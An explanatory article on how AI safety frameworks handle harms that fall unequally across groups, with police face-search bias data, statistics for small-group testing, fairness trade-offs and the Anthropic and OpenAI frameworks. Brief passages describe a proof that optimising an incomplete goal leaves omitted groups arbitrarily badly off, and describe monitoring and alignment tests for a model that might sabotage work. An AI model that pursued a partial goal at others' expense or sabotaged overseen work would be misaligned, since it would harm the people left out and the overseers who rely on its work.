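# How AI safety frameworks treat harms that fall unequally by gender, age, ethnicity, income and geography

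## What distributional harm is and why it is often kept apart from AI safety

Distributional harm is harm that falls more heavily on some groups than on others, whatever its total size. An AI system can cause it and still score well overall, because an overall score combines the results for everyone. AI safety is the field of research, testing and rule-making aimed at preventing AI systems from doing serious damage. When governments adopted the term "AI safety" in 2023, they applied it mainly to the misuse of powerful models and the loss of human control over them. Discrimination remained largely a topic for a separate field, AI ethics, though people in both fields dispute that division.

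A face-search system that British police use shows how a good average can hide a bad result. An officer submits a picture of an unknown person, such as a security camera image, and the software looks for similar faces among roughly 19 million custody photographs. Police run about 25,000 such searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports the results of a test that the Home Office commissioned. The testers searched for 401 volunteers in a database of about 180,000 images, with equal numbers of men and women and of Asian, Black and white people. The software gives each pair of faces a similarity score and lists only those above a threshold.

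At a threshold of 0.8, the software found the right person in 99.0% of the searches where that person was in the database. Where the person was absent, it returned a false match in 2.7% of searches. This false match rate was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. Among Black people, it was 0.4% for men and 9.9% for women. This is an intersectional harm, one that appears or grows only where two or more traits combine. The rates for all women (3.8%) and for all Black people both understate the rate for Black women. The rate also differed by age, at 5.2% for people in their twenties and 0.1% for those over 41. The sample held only 60 Black women, so the 9.9% is a rough estimate, but the gap between them and Black men is very unlikely to be due to chance.

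A false match in a face recognition search harms someone in the database, who may become a suspect. That person is usually of the same sex and ethnicity as the person in the submitted picture, who loses nothing by the error.

The Home Office's summary reported a success rate of over 99% at the threshold police use, but did not state the threshold. It added that "in a limited set of circumstances" the software wrongly lists some groups more often. In the National Physical Laboratory's figures, the success rate exceeds 99% only at thresholds of about 0.8 or lower. At 0.7, the software returned a false match in 71.6% of searches for Black women who were not in the database, compared with 8.4% for white men.

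### Three forms of harm

Researchers usually sort such harms by what a person loses. This practice dates to 2017, when Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford and two colleagues distinguished allocative from representational harm. Crawford brought the distinction to a wider audience that year in a conference keynote, "The Trouble with Bias", and Suresh and Guttag (2019) adopted it in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*. Other writers later added quality-of-service harm. In *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, Shelby and colleagues (2022) reviewed 172 articles and frameworks and found strong agreement on these three terms.

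Allocative harm is the wrongful loss of a resource or opportunity, such as a job, a loan or medical treatment. Amazon, for example, built a program to screen résumés and scrapped it after finding that it had a gender bias. Representational harm occurs when a system's output demeans a group, stereotypes it or leaves it out, even if nobody loses a job or a loan as a result. In 2013 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney showed that searches for names common among Black Americans brought up more advertisements containing the word "arrest" than searches for names common among white Americans.

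Quality-of-service harm occurs when a system works less well, or less safely, for one group than for another. Shelby and colleagues cite a speech recognition study that found word error rates of 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. Black speakers told researchers that they change how they talk so that the software will recognize their words.

One system can do several of these things at once. Speech software that mishears an applicant in a recorded job interview serves them poorly and can also lose them the job. The police case fits the scheme less easily, because the woman whom the software wrongly lists does not use it and has not been refused a loan or a job. Shelby and colleagues have two further categories, interpersonal harm (such as stalking and harassment) and societal harm, and they place wrongful arrest under societal harm. A safety policy that covered only the three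 standard forms could therefore miss her case. This is why precise labels matter, and *Back to the Communities* (2025), a study of image generators, warns that the catch-all term "algorithmic bias" can obscure who bears the consequences.

### Five dimensions, unevenly protected

Gender, age, ethnicity, income and geography differ in their legal standing. British equality law lists nine protected characteristics, including age, race and sex but not income or place of residence. In *Banning discrimination on grounds of socioeconomic disadvantage* (2022), Olivier De Schutter, then the UN special rapporteur on extreme poverty, called a ban on such discrimination an essential tool against poverty. Davies (2022), who interviewed him for the *Guardian*, reported that France treats discrimination on grounds of poverty as a criminal offence and that Quebec forbids discrimination by "social condition".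 Many other countries hesitate because poverty, unlike race or age, is not a fixed identity. De Schutter accepts this in principle but says poverty is still a trap that people struggle to escape.

The law also affects what testers look for. The Home Office says it designed the face-search test to find effects on protected characteristics, "in particular race, age and gender". The results therefore contain no figure for income, so nobody can tell from them whether poorer people fared worse.

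A deeper reason income can escape measurement is that the usual fairness measures compare people inside a single system. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, by the Princeton computer scientist Narayanan (2025), illustrates this with hiring software. Some employers make applicants play computer games, such as deciding when to pop a virtual balloon, and use software to infer their personality. Retail and call-centre applicants face these tools, but the engineers and psychologists who build them rarely do. If such a tool treats men and women, and Black and white applicants, exactly alike, it passes a bias audit, even though any indignity or arbitrariness it brings still falls mostly on people with low pay.

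Geography raises a similar difficulty, since the people being compared may live under different governments. New America's *Unlocking a Just AI Transition* (2023) argues that poorer countries have strong budget reasons to adopt automated tools and fewer institutions able to find bias in them, but it gives no measurements to support this.

### Frameworks, cards and triggers

Unlike a police face search system, which does one job, general-purpose AI can do many kinds of task. It includes the models behind chatbots and agents. Several developers of the most capable models have published a frontier safety framework, a policy that sets out which dangerous abilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. They usually also publish a system card with each model, which describes the model's safety tests and their results.

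A trigger is a result or finding that obliges the developer to act, and it connects a test to a decision. Suppose a framework names help with biological weapons as a danger. The company tests a new model before release, compares the result with a threshold it set beforehand, and must add safeguards or delay the release if the model has crossed it. A system card can also contain results with no trigger attached. If a company reports both a bias score and a weapons score, but its framework sets a threshold only for weapons, the bias score could double without obliging the company to act.

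### How ethics and safety came apart

Research on discrimination by algorithms is older than these documents. Narayanan, a former member of the movement around this research and now a critic of it, dates the research to a little over a decade before 2025. Its best-known case is a 2016 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica of COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had flagged Black people as high risk at nearly twice the rate of white people. Civil rights groups, academics and journalists formed a coalition around such findings. According to Narayanan, companies found talk of fairness much less threatening than demands for systemic reform, so they adopted it as "AI ethics" or "responsible AI" and reduced it to principles that technical adjustments could satisfy. He credits the movement with real corrections,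 including Amazon's, but only where public scrutiny or the threat of legal action forced companies to act.

AI safety developed in a different community. At a Stanford workshop in November 2023, the researcher Shazeda Ahmed described its close ties to effective altruism, a movement to do the most good with limited means, and to longtermism, the view that the far future deserves great moral weight. According to *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (Valenzuela and Harding, 2024), Ahmed said the community sustains itself through its own online forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, prize competitions, and research that comes largely from AI companies and from nonprofits with effective-altruist funding. The two fields therefore had separate vocabularies and funding before any government chose between them.

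The British government made such a choice when it convened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. It limited the meeting to "frontier AI", meaning the most capable general-purpose models, and sorted the risks into misuse and loss of control. On the opening day, Swali (2023), in *Gender is the missing frontier at the UK's AI Safety Summit*, objected that the published programme alluded to "global inequalities" but never specifically mentioned gender. Swali, then at the think tank Chatham House, also argued that the summit's own topics involved gender. Misuse includes sexual deepfakes, whose targets are often women. A biological weapon can damage fertility and so affect the sexes differently. Medical models can also fail unequally, and in one study those that predict liver disease missed it more often in women than in men.

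Her evidence was the programme, which shows what the organisers listed but not what delegates discussed. New America published a related complaint the day before the summit. It accepted that fears of malicious use and loss of control were valid, but argued that defining safety only in those terms would overlook the most likely harms, including the loss of call-centre and outsourcing jobs in the Philippines, India and Kenya.

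The subjects are also kept apart for a technical reason. Most fairness researchers agree that what counts as fair depends on the setting, and a general-purpose model has no single setting. Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, give the example of a model trained never to produce racist language, which may be useless for finding the clauses in old American property deeds that barred people of certain races from owning or occupying a home. They conclude that rules for general-purpose models should require developers and deployers to gather and disclose information rather than prescribe fair outcomes in advance. They also find that existing AI rules are less specific about fairness than about safety, security and catastrophic risk. Their argument counts against a universal fairness score for a chatbot, but much less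 against fairness requirements for a face-search system, whose setting is known.

An argument from technical safety research reconnects the two fields. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell studied a person who cares about several things but can write only some of them into a machine's goal. They showed that, under mild assumptions, a machine that keeps optimising the incomplete goal eventually leaves that person arbitrarily badly off, because it takes value away from whatever the goal omits. At the Stanford workshop, Hadfield-Menell reinterpreted the same mathematics, replacing the things one person values with groups of people.

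In a simple model, three communities hold amounts x₁, x₂ and x₃ of a resource whose total is fixed, and each gains from having more. The system's goal is u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂), which leaves out the third community. Moving any unit from the third community to either of the others raises the score, so full optimisation drives x₃ to zero. The third community misses the gains and also loses what it had. According to Valenzuela and Harding, audience members replied that the proof assumes independent interests. If the communities' fortunes rise and fall together, the system may have to look after the third to serve the other two. How closely real systems match the model is an open question, but safety researchers already regard damage from an incomplete goal as their concern.

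### Measuring, reporting and acting

Whether a safety regime deals with unequal harm depends on three things: whether anyone measures the harm for each group, whether anyone reports the results and to whom, and whether anyone then has to act on them. A regime can do well on one and fail on the next, as the police case shows.

The bias was measured, but reporting was slow and partial. Home Office tests in 2022 had already found more false matches for women than for men, and the later laboratory test was far more detailed. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, found from internal documents that police chiefs learned of the laboratory's findings in September 2024. The public did not learn of them until December 2025. In the Information Commissioner's Office's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology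 report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney said that the office, which regulates data protection, had heard of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies.

The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, quickly ordered a higher threshold that greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches yielding a possible match then fell from 56% to 14%, forces complained of lost leads, and the council reversed its order the following month. Those percentages include both true and false matches, so they don't show how much useful evidence the police gave up. In laboratory tests, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 removed every false match but cut correct identifications from 99.0% to 91.9%, using better photographs than security cameras usually provide. At 0.9, the software found 97.9% of Asian subjects but 86.9% of Black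 subjects.

The Home Office points out that a trained operator and an investigating officer check every match, and that a match is not evidence. The laboratory did not test how well those checks work. According to Wilding and Boffey, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, but it is not known how many people officers had questioned after a false match.

Raman and colleagues note that publishing a disparity sometimes shames an organisation into changing course, but does not guarantee change. In November 2026 the government set out plans for mandatory independent testing for bias by age, gender and race in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). The plans also include a watchdog that could ask a court to stop a force from using the technology if the force broke the rules. The announcement gives no figure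 for the largest acceptable gap between groups. The Home Office had expected to bring a replacement algorithm into use in 2026, but it will reach forces from 2027.

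## How harm to groups is calculated, and how an average hides it

The harm rate of an AI system is the share of cases in which its output or decision is harmful. The overall rate is a weighted average of the rates for each group:

R = Σ p_g × r_g

Here p_g is group g's share of all cases, r_g is the harm rate within that group, and Σ sums over the groups. Each rate is weighted by the group's share, so a small group can have a very high harm rate without raising R much.

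Suppose a company will release a chatbot only if fewer than 1% of its answers are harmful. For 95% of users, 0.5% of answers are harmful. For the other 5% of users, 4% are. If everyone uses the chatbot equally often, the overall rate is

R = 0.95 × 0.5% + 0.05 × 4% = 0.475% + 0.2% = 0.675%

and the chatbot passes. Yet the small group suffers about 30% of the harm (0.2 out of 0.675), six times its share of users. Its rate could climb to 10.5% before the overall rate reached the limit. An update could even improve the overall figure at the small group's expense. If the majority's rate fell to 0.3% and the small group's rose to 7%, R would drop to 0.635%.

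Three simple measures show the inequality. The gap is the highest group rate minus the lowest, here 3.5 percentage points. The ratio is the highest divided by the lowest, here 8. The worst-group rate is the highest rate itself, here 4%. A ratio of 8 can reflect a trivial difference, such as between 0.001% and 0.008%, and a developer can close a gap by making the system worse for the majority. The worst-group rate suits a safety limit best because it falls only when the worst-off group does better. A 1% cap on it would have blocked this release.

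All three require disaggregated evaluation, which means reporting a test result separately for each group. Barocas, Krones and colleagues (2021) call the idea conceptually simple in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, but warn that design choices, such as which groups to compare, influence the results.

### Gender Shades and the choice of groups

The classic demonstration is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested how well products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ guessed whether a face belonged to a man or a woman. The test images were official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist classified each person's skin on a standard six-point scale, which the researchers split into lighter and darker halves.

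| Error rate | All faces | Lighter men | Lighter women | Darker men | Darker women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 0.0% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 20.8% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 0.8% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 34.5% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 0.3% | 7.1% | 12.0% | 34.7% |

Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the faces and about 61% to 72% of the errors. Checking one trait at a time would have misidentified who was affected. Face++ classified darker-skinned men more accurately than any other group, but its error rates of 16.5% on darker faces and 4.7% on lighter ones would have suggested a problem with darker skin in general.

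The study also shows how much an overall score depends on who is in the test. An existing US government set of test faces contained 4.4% darker-skinned women and 59.4% lighter-skinned men. Putting those shares into the formula, with the same software and the same error rate for each group, lowers IBM's overall error from 12.1% to 5.1%.

European portraits tended to be sharper than African ones, so the researchers repeated the comparison on the South African portraits alone. All of Microsoft's errors in that subset were on darker-skinned women. The subset included only about 27 lighter-skinned women, too few to conclude much from the absence of errors among them. Buolamwini and Gebru also caution that skin colour may not be the direct cause, since it may be correlated with facial shapes or styles of dress and grooming that were rare in the training data. The tests date from spring 2017 and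 are no guide to current products, but they remain good evidence for the method.

A system can pass every check on single traits while treating combinations of those traits as unequally as possible. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, imagine a population divided evenly by sex and by race, and a system that accepts only Black men and white women. It accepts 50% of each sex and 50% of each race, but rejects every Black woman and every white man. They found milder versions of this pattern when applying standard methods to real data. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes a 2019 follow-up in which common techniques for making models fair often equalised results for single traits but left substantial inequality between combinations.

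### How many cases a test needs

Reporting small groups separately is difficult because a random sample includes few prompts from each. Suppose the company tests its chatbot on 1,000 prompts picked at random from real use. About 50 will come from the small group, and if the group's true rate is 4%, about 2 of those will produce harmful answers. Two harmful answers in 50 give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 13.5%, so the company can't tell whether the group's rate is just over the 1% limit or more than ten times the limit. There is also a 13% chance that the 50 prompts produce no harmful answers at all.

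That interval comes from Wilson's formula, where p is the observed rate, n is the number of prompts and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

[ p + z²/2n ± z√( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

The more familiar formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives −1.4% to 9.4%, but a harm rate can't be negative. When a test finds no failures, this formula gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies certainty. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tens of thousands of small AI tests for which they knew the true values. With 100 questions, the familiar formula's "95%" intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and less often on smaller tests. They recommend Wilson's formula or a simple Bayesian method. They add that the same problem arises when testers split a large benchmark into small parts, as they do when they break results down by group.

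To show with 95% confidence that a group's harm rate is below 1%, a tester needs about 300 independent prompts for that group, with no failures. If the true harm rate is r, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent prompts is (1 − r)ⁿ. At a rate of 1%, this chance falls to 5% when n reaches 299. In practice 300 is a minimum. A group with a true rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of showing no failures in 300 prompts, and if any prompt fails, the tester needs a larger sample to show that the rate is below 1%. Prompts that share a template also tend to fail together, so 300 variations on 30 templates provide less information than 300 unrelated prompts.

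Dividing users into 3 gender categories, 4 age bands, 6 ethnic groups, 4 income bands and 10 regions produces 2,880 combinations. At 300 prompts per combination, the test needs 864,000 prompts. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) describes the general pattern, in which n yes-or-no traits produce 2ⁿ groups and a single performance estimate for each group loses its meaning as the group's data shrink.

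This problem is more serious for some systems than for others. A company can generate 864,000 chatbot prompts by machine, but someone must still judge the answers, and a majority vote among the judges can hide a minority's view of what is harmful. A face-search test needs real people, and the British police test had 401 volunteers.

Testers often leave out the smallest groups. *meval* (2025), a software toolbox for analysing model performance, lets users set a minimum group size. A minimum keeps the results readable, but the excluded people may be the ones at most risk. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) instead offers a partly Bayesian method that gives a range of uncertainty even for very small groups. The range will often be wide, but the group stays in the results.

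### When chance looks like inequality

Small samples also produce false alarms. Take 100 groups of 50 people and a system that is right 80% of the time for every group. By chance alone, the best and worst groups will typically differ by about 28 percentage points. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, simulated this situation and others. They found that the gap, the ratio and every other summary measure they examined overstated the true inequality. For the variance, a measure of how widely the group results are spread, they derived the size of the error:

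expected observed variance = true variance + average sampling variance

Subtracting an estimate of the last term corrects the result. Without the correction, a system can seem more unequal by language than by age just because there are more languages than age bands. Lum and colleagues tried the method on a model that predicts income from 1994 US census records. The uncorrected figures showed a clear difference by race and by age in how often the model identified high earners. After correction, the data were compatible with no difference, but they did not prove equality, since some groups were tiny.

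*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) uses "resolution limit" for the point at which statistical uncertainty exceeds the disparity being measured. It proposes counting only the part of a gap that chance cannot explain, measured as the distance from zero to the nearer end of the confidence interval. Suppose the chatbot test finds 2 failures in 50 for the small group and 5 in 950 for everyone else. The observed gap is about 3.5 percentage points, with a standard 95% interval from about 0.5 to 13 points, so the measure would record a gap of about 0.5 points.

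This makes sense during training, because it avoids reducing a model's accuracy to fix differences that don't exist. In a safety test, however, it lets a developer improve its score by testing a group less, since fewer tests widen the interval and shrink the recorded gap. A safety rule can instead put the burden of proof on the developer by requiring the upper end of each group's interval to fall below the limit. Fifty prompts would then never be enough, because even with no failures the upper end of the interval would be well above 1%. However, some systems would fail only because nobody had gathered enough data.

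### Searching for the worst-treated group

Kearns and colleagues propose a way for testers to find unequally treated groups without examining every combination of traits. An auditor trains a second model to predict the system's decisions from people's protected traits alone. If the second model predicts them better than a trivial guess, the traits it relies on point to a group that the system treats differently.

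Kearns and colleagues proved that searching for badly treated groups is as hard as a well-known problem in machine learning, so no fast method can be guaranteed to succeed in every case. Ordinary learning methods often work anyway. On a dataset about communities and crime with 18 protected attributes, the researchers used simple regression both to find badly treated groups and to train a replacement system with roughly equal false positive rates across groups. The auditor must decide in advance what kinds of group count, because otherwise any imperfect system is "unfair" to the group made up of everyone it got wrong.

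Their definition of fairness contains a choice that matters for small groups. A system passes if, for every group g,

α(g) × β(g) ≤ γ

where α is the group's share of the population, β is the difference between its rate and the overall rate, and γ is the tolerance. In the chatbot example, the small group's score is 0.05 × 3.325 points, or about 0.17 points, which passes a tolerance of half a point. Since β can't exceed 100%, a group that makes up less than γ of the population can never fail the audit, even if the system harms every member.

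Kearns and colleagues include α because nobody can estimate rates reliably for tiny groups. Including it also greatly reduces the data they need, which grows roughly with the number of traits instead of the number of combinations. But the method needs less data because it tolerates large disparities in small groups. This kind of audit can find large hidden groups that a system treats badly, but it cannot replace a limit on the worst-group rate.

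### Definitions of fairness that conflict

A system that makes predictions about people can make more than one kind of error, and people disagree about which error rates should be equal across groups. The standard example is COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Most of the debate is about three definitions of fairness.

- Demographic parity: the system flags the same share of each group as high risk.
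- Equalised odds: the false positive rate (the share of people flagged among those who do not reoffend) is the same in each group, and so is the false negative rate (the share missed among those who do).
- Calibration: people with the same score are equally likely to reoffend, whichever group they belong to. For a yes-or-no flag, the counterpart is predictive parity, which means that the same share of flagged people reoffends in each group.

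ProPublica's figures showed that COMPAS violated equalised odds. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that it satisfied predictive parity. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both were right and that satisfying predictive parity led COMPAS to violate equalised odds. In the data, which cover 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, the base rates (the shares of each group who reoffended) were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

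The argument needs only counting. Among N defendants with base rate b, the number who reoffend is bN. If FNR is the false negative rate, the program correctly flags bN(1 − FNR) of them. Let PPV be the share of flagged people who reoffend. Then for every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the (1 − b)N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

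FPR = b/(1 − b) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose that in both groups 60% of flagged people reoffend (the PPV) and the program misses 40% of those who do. The false positive rate is then about 42% in a group where 51% of people reoffend (the base rate) and about 26% in a group where 39% do. So if PPV is equal and the base rates differ, the false positive rate, the false negative rate or both must differ.

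Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. Let x be the average score of people who do not reoffend and y the average score of those who do. The version of equalised odds for scores requires x and y to be the same in both groups. Calibration requires a group's average score to equal its base rate, because if 30% of the people who score 30% reoffend, and so on for every score, the scores add up to the number of reoffenders. Each group must therefore satisfy

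(1 − b)x + by = b, or x = b/(1 − b) × (1 − y)

If the base rate b differs between the groups, the same x and y satisfy both equations only when y = 1 and x = 0, which is perfect prediction. The conditions can therefore hold together only if prediction is perfect or base rates are equal, and they can approximately hold only if one of those is approximately true.

Demographic parity, which requires equal average scores across groups, also conflicts with calibration and equalised odds when groups have different base rates. Calibration requires each group's average score to match its base rate, so the averages must differ. Equalised odds allows equal averages only if people who reoffend score no higher than people who don't, which would make the scores useless.

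Kleinberg and colleagues decline to say which definition should be given up, and the mathematics can't settle it. The base rates are also questionable, because recidivism in this debate usually means a new arrest. Heavier policing of one group would raise its measured rate, and a calibrated score would reproduce that distortion. A rule that demands "no bias" is incomplete until it names a measure, since a developer could otherwise choose one that its system passes. The theorem concerns predictions of outcomes that are more common in one group than another. It does not rule out every fairness requirement, and a rule could still cap the rate of harmful chatbot answers for every group.

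### Why group scores can mislead

Even a large, well-designed test with an agreed measure can mislead. For example, a medical model might estimate every patient's risk of a disease exactly. If each patient's risk is either 10% or 90% in one group and either 40% or 60% in another, the best possible yes-or-no predictions will be wrong for 10% of the first group and 40% of the second, because outcomes are harder to predict when the risk is closer to 50%. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that even the best possible model will generally perform unequally when groups differ in their circumstances.

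Equal scores can also hide harm to a group. If a dataset omits sick people more often in one group than in others, a model can score equally well for every group in the data and still fail that group in real life. Choosing the wrong thing to predict can have the same effect. Raman and colleagues mention health models that use past medical costs as a stand-in for illness. Such a model could predict costs equally well for every group and still overlook people who were ill but received little care.

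Pfohl and colleagues suggest adding a controlled comparison. The tester reweights the whole population to resemble the group in factors such as age and medical history, then compares the model's performance on the two. If the difference disappears, the factors used in the reweighting explain it. They tried this on US census data, comparing racial and ethnic groups. For a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000, the other information about people explained much of the difference in performance. For a model that predicts enrolment in public health insurance, that information generally did not explain the difference, and giving the model people's race or ethnicity improved its predictions for nearly every group.

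Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that a poor model can pass the controlled comparison, because the test does not always separate unavoidable errors from errors due to bad fitting. Using the test also means assuming that accurate prediction is what fairness requires and that the recorded outcomes are correct.

A difference between groups can still be a harm when its cause is known, because patients in the harder-to-predict group receive more wrong diagnoses whatever the cause. Retraining might help if the model fits the group badly, while better information and more human review might help if the cases are hard. A safety limit should therefore apply to the group's actual harm rate, and the controlled comparison should be used only to find the cause of the difference.

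### Weighting losses by income

The formula for R counts every harm as one, whether it is an insulting answer or a lost home. Multiplying each harm by a severity score would fix this if people agreed on the scores, but they often don't. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that curators of a public database of AI incidents often gave the same incident different severity ratings. The paper favors ranking harms by severity, without specifying how much worse one is than another.

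Money seems easier, because everyone's losses are in the same unit. But losing $100 hurts a poor person more than a rich one. Economists express this with a weight:

w = (reference income ÷ person's income)^η

The exponent η (eta) sets how quickly an extra dollar loses value as income rises. At η = 0, every dollar counts the same. At η = 1, a loss matters in proportion to the share of income it takes. If the reference income is $60,000 a year, a person on $15,000 has a weight of 60,000 ÷ 15,000 = 4 at η = 1, so a $100 loss to them counts as much as a $400 loss to someone on $60,000.

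Suppose each harmful answer in the chatbot example costs the user $100, and the small group has the lower income. Without weights, the small group bears about 30% of the harm. With a weight of 4, its harm rises from 0.2 to 0.8, while the majority's stays at 0.475, so its share of the total becomes about 63%. At η = 2, the weight is 16 and the share is 87%.

The main objection to such weights is that the result depends heavily on η, which is partly a moral judgement about how much priority to give the poor. A regulator could choose the value that produces the answer it wants. Leaving out the weights still involves that judgement, because it sets η at zero. Laws do this when they define a catastrophe by its total damage in dollars. By that measure, the same flood or cyberattack is a greater disaster in a rich district than in a poor one, because the property there costs more.

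Another objection is that governments should keep total losses as low as possible and help poor people through taxes and benefits, which can reach them more directly than a rule about software. This objection holds only if governments actually pay the compensation. It is least convincing when a company in one country causes losses in another, because the two populations share no tax system.

Income weights also make sense only for losses of money. A wrongful arrest is no less serious for someone with a high income. But if an assessor converts the arrest into lost earnings, a week in custody costs a person earning $60,000 four times as much as a person earning $15,000, and giving the lower earner's loss a weight of 4 only makes the two losses equal.

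## What company safety frameworks and model reports cover

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish frameworks that set out what the companies will do if a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Neither framework has a trigger for harm that falls more heavily on some groups than on others. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) reports the same gap in most developers' frameworks and names two exceptions, the chipmaker NVIDIA and the model developer Cohere.

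Twelve companies published or updated a frontier safety framework in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), although most such commitments are still voluntary. A company can study and correct unequal harm without a framework, but then it decides each time how much a bad result matters.

### How a trigger works in practice

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three "tracked categories" of danger: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. For each one, OpenAI describes two levels of ability in advance. A model at the High level makes an existing danger significantly worse, for example by helping someone with basic training to make a known biological weapon. A model at the Critical level creates a new kind of danger, for example by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new pathogen.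 The procedure has five steps:

1. Before release, staff run automated tests. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI chose beforehand as a sign that a model may have reached one of the levels.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, reviews the results and decides whether the model has reached the level. It can first ask for deeper tests, such as laboratory studies or attacks by human experts.
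3. If the model has reached the level, staff select safeguards and report on how well they work and how much risk remains.
4. The committee judges whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough. It then recommends release, further testing or stronger protection.
5. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

OpenAI commits not to release a model at the High level until it has adequate safeguards. A model at the Critical level needs them during development too, and under the 2025 text OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate.

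The procedure leaves a lot to judgement. The committee weighs all the evidence, rather than test scores alone, to decide whether a model has reached a level. OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection, provided that OpenAI announces the change, stays more protective than the rival and does not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

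The procedure affected a major release in August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in a forthcoming model called Astra. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected computer systems and develop working attacks on them without a person guiding each step. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI then encrypted saved copies of the model, monitored all work in which the model used tools, and added alignment tests that the model had to pass before internal use. It paused any work that did not comply. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the announcement, as its first model at the Critical level.

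OpenAI acted in this case before it had proof of the danger. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, describes how OpenAI has also treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule that out. If OpenAI applied this approach to group harm, it would have to treat a small group as at risk until it had tested enough prompts to rule out a high harm rate.

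### What Anthropic now promises

Anthropic used to make a firmer commitment than it does today. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, reports that the first version of the company's policy (2023) committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of danger. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic still promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

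Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. The version that took effect in July separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not commit to following on its own. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

Anthropic's current policy has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one for known weapons and one for new ones. The third concerns AI systems that could sabotage the work people rely on them for and so make a later global catastrophe much more likely. The fourth concerns AI that automates research, and Anthropic would consider it met if, for example, its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

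Anthropic's firm promises are mostly to explain its decisions. Every three to six months it publishes a risk report, which must state how much risk remains from each danger and why the benefits justify it. The chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final decision. If their case depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must also approve the report. Anthropic promises to delay a model only in limited circumstances, chiefly when it has a clear lead in building AI that can automate AI research, but its log of changes says it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit (Anthropic, 2026).

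If Anthropic added unequal harm to this policy, it would therefore publish an assessment and a named person would make a decision, but there would be no automatic halt. That would still be a change, because no threshold in the policy currently covers unequal harm. Staff can report breaches of the policy through protected channels, and the company must investigate, but an employee who found that a new model's errors had doubled for one ethnic group would have no breach to report. The outside experts who review the risk reports are also unlikely to notice the problem, because Anthropic selects them for their knowledge of tests for dangerous abilities.

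Anthropic says it aims to make sure the benefits of its models exceed their costs. A model can meet that aim while one group receives most of the benefits and another bears most of the costs.

### Where discrimination appears

The table compares the current texts from Anthropic and OpenAI with Silva's account of other developers' frameworks.

| Framework | Main risks covered | Place of discrimination | Action required over discrimination |
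|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, scaling policy | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research | No threshold; "other concerns" left to usage rules and research | None |
| OpenAI, preparedness framework | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Preventing bias mentioned as work outside the framework | None |
| OpenAI, governance framework | Cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation, loss of control | No category | None |
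| NVIDIA, according to Silva | Includes unlawful discrimination | Covered when it happens "at scale" | Review by an independent ethics committee |
| Cohere, according to Silva | Includes harm in ordinary use | Discriminatory outcomes covered | None reported |
| Most others, according to Silva | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control | No trigger | None |

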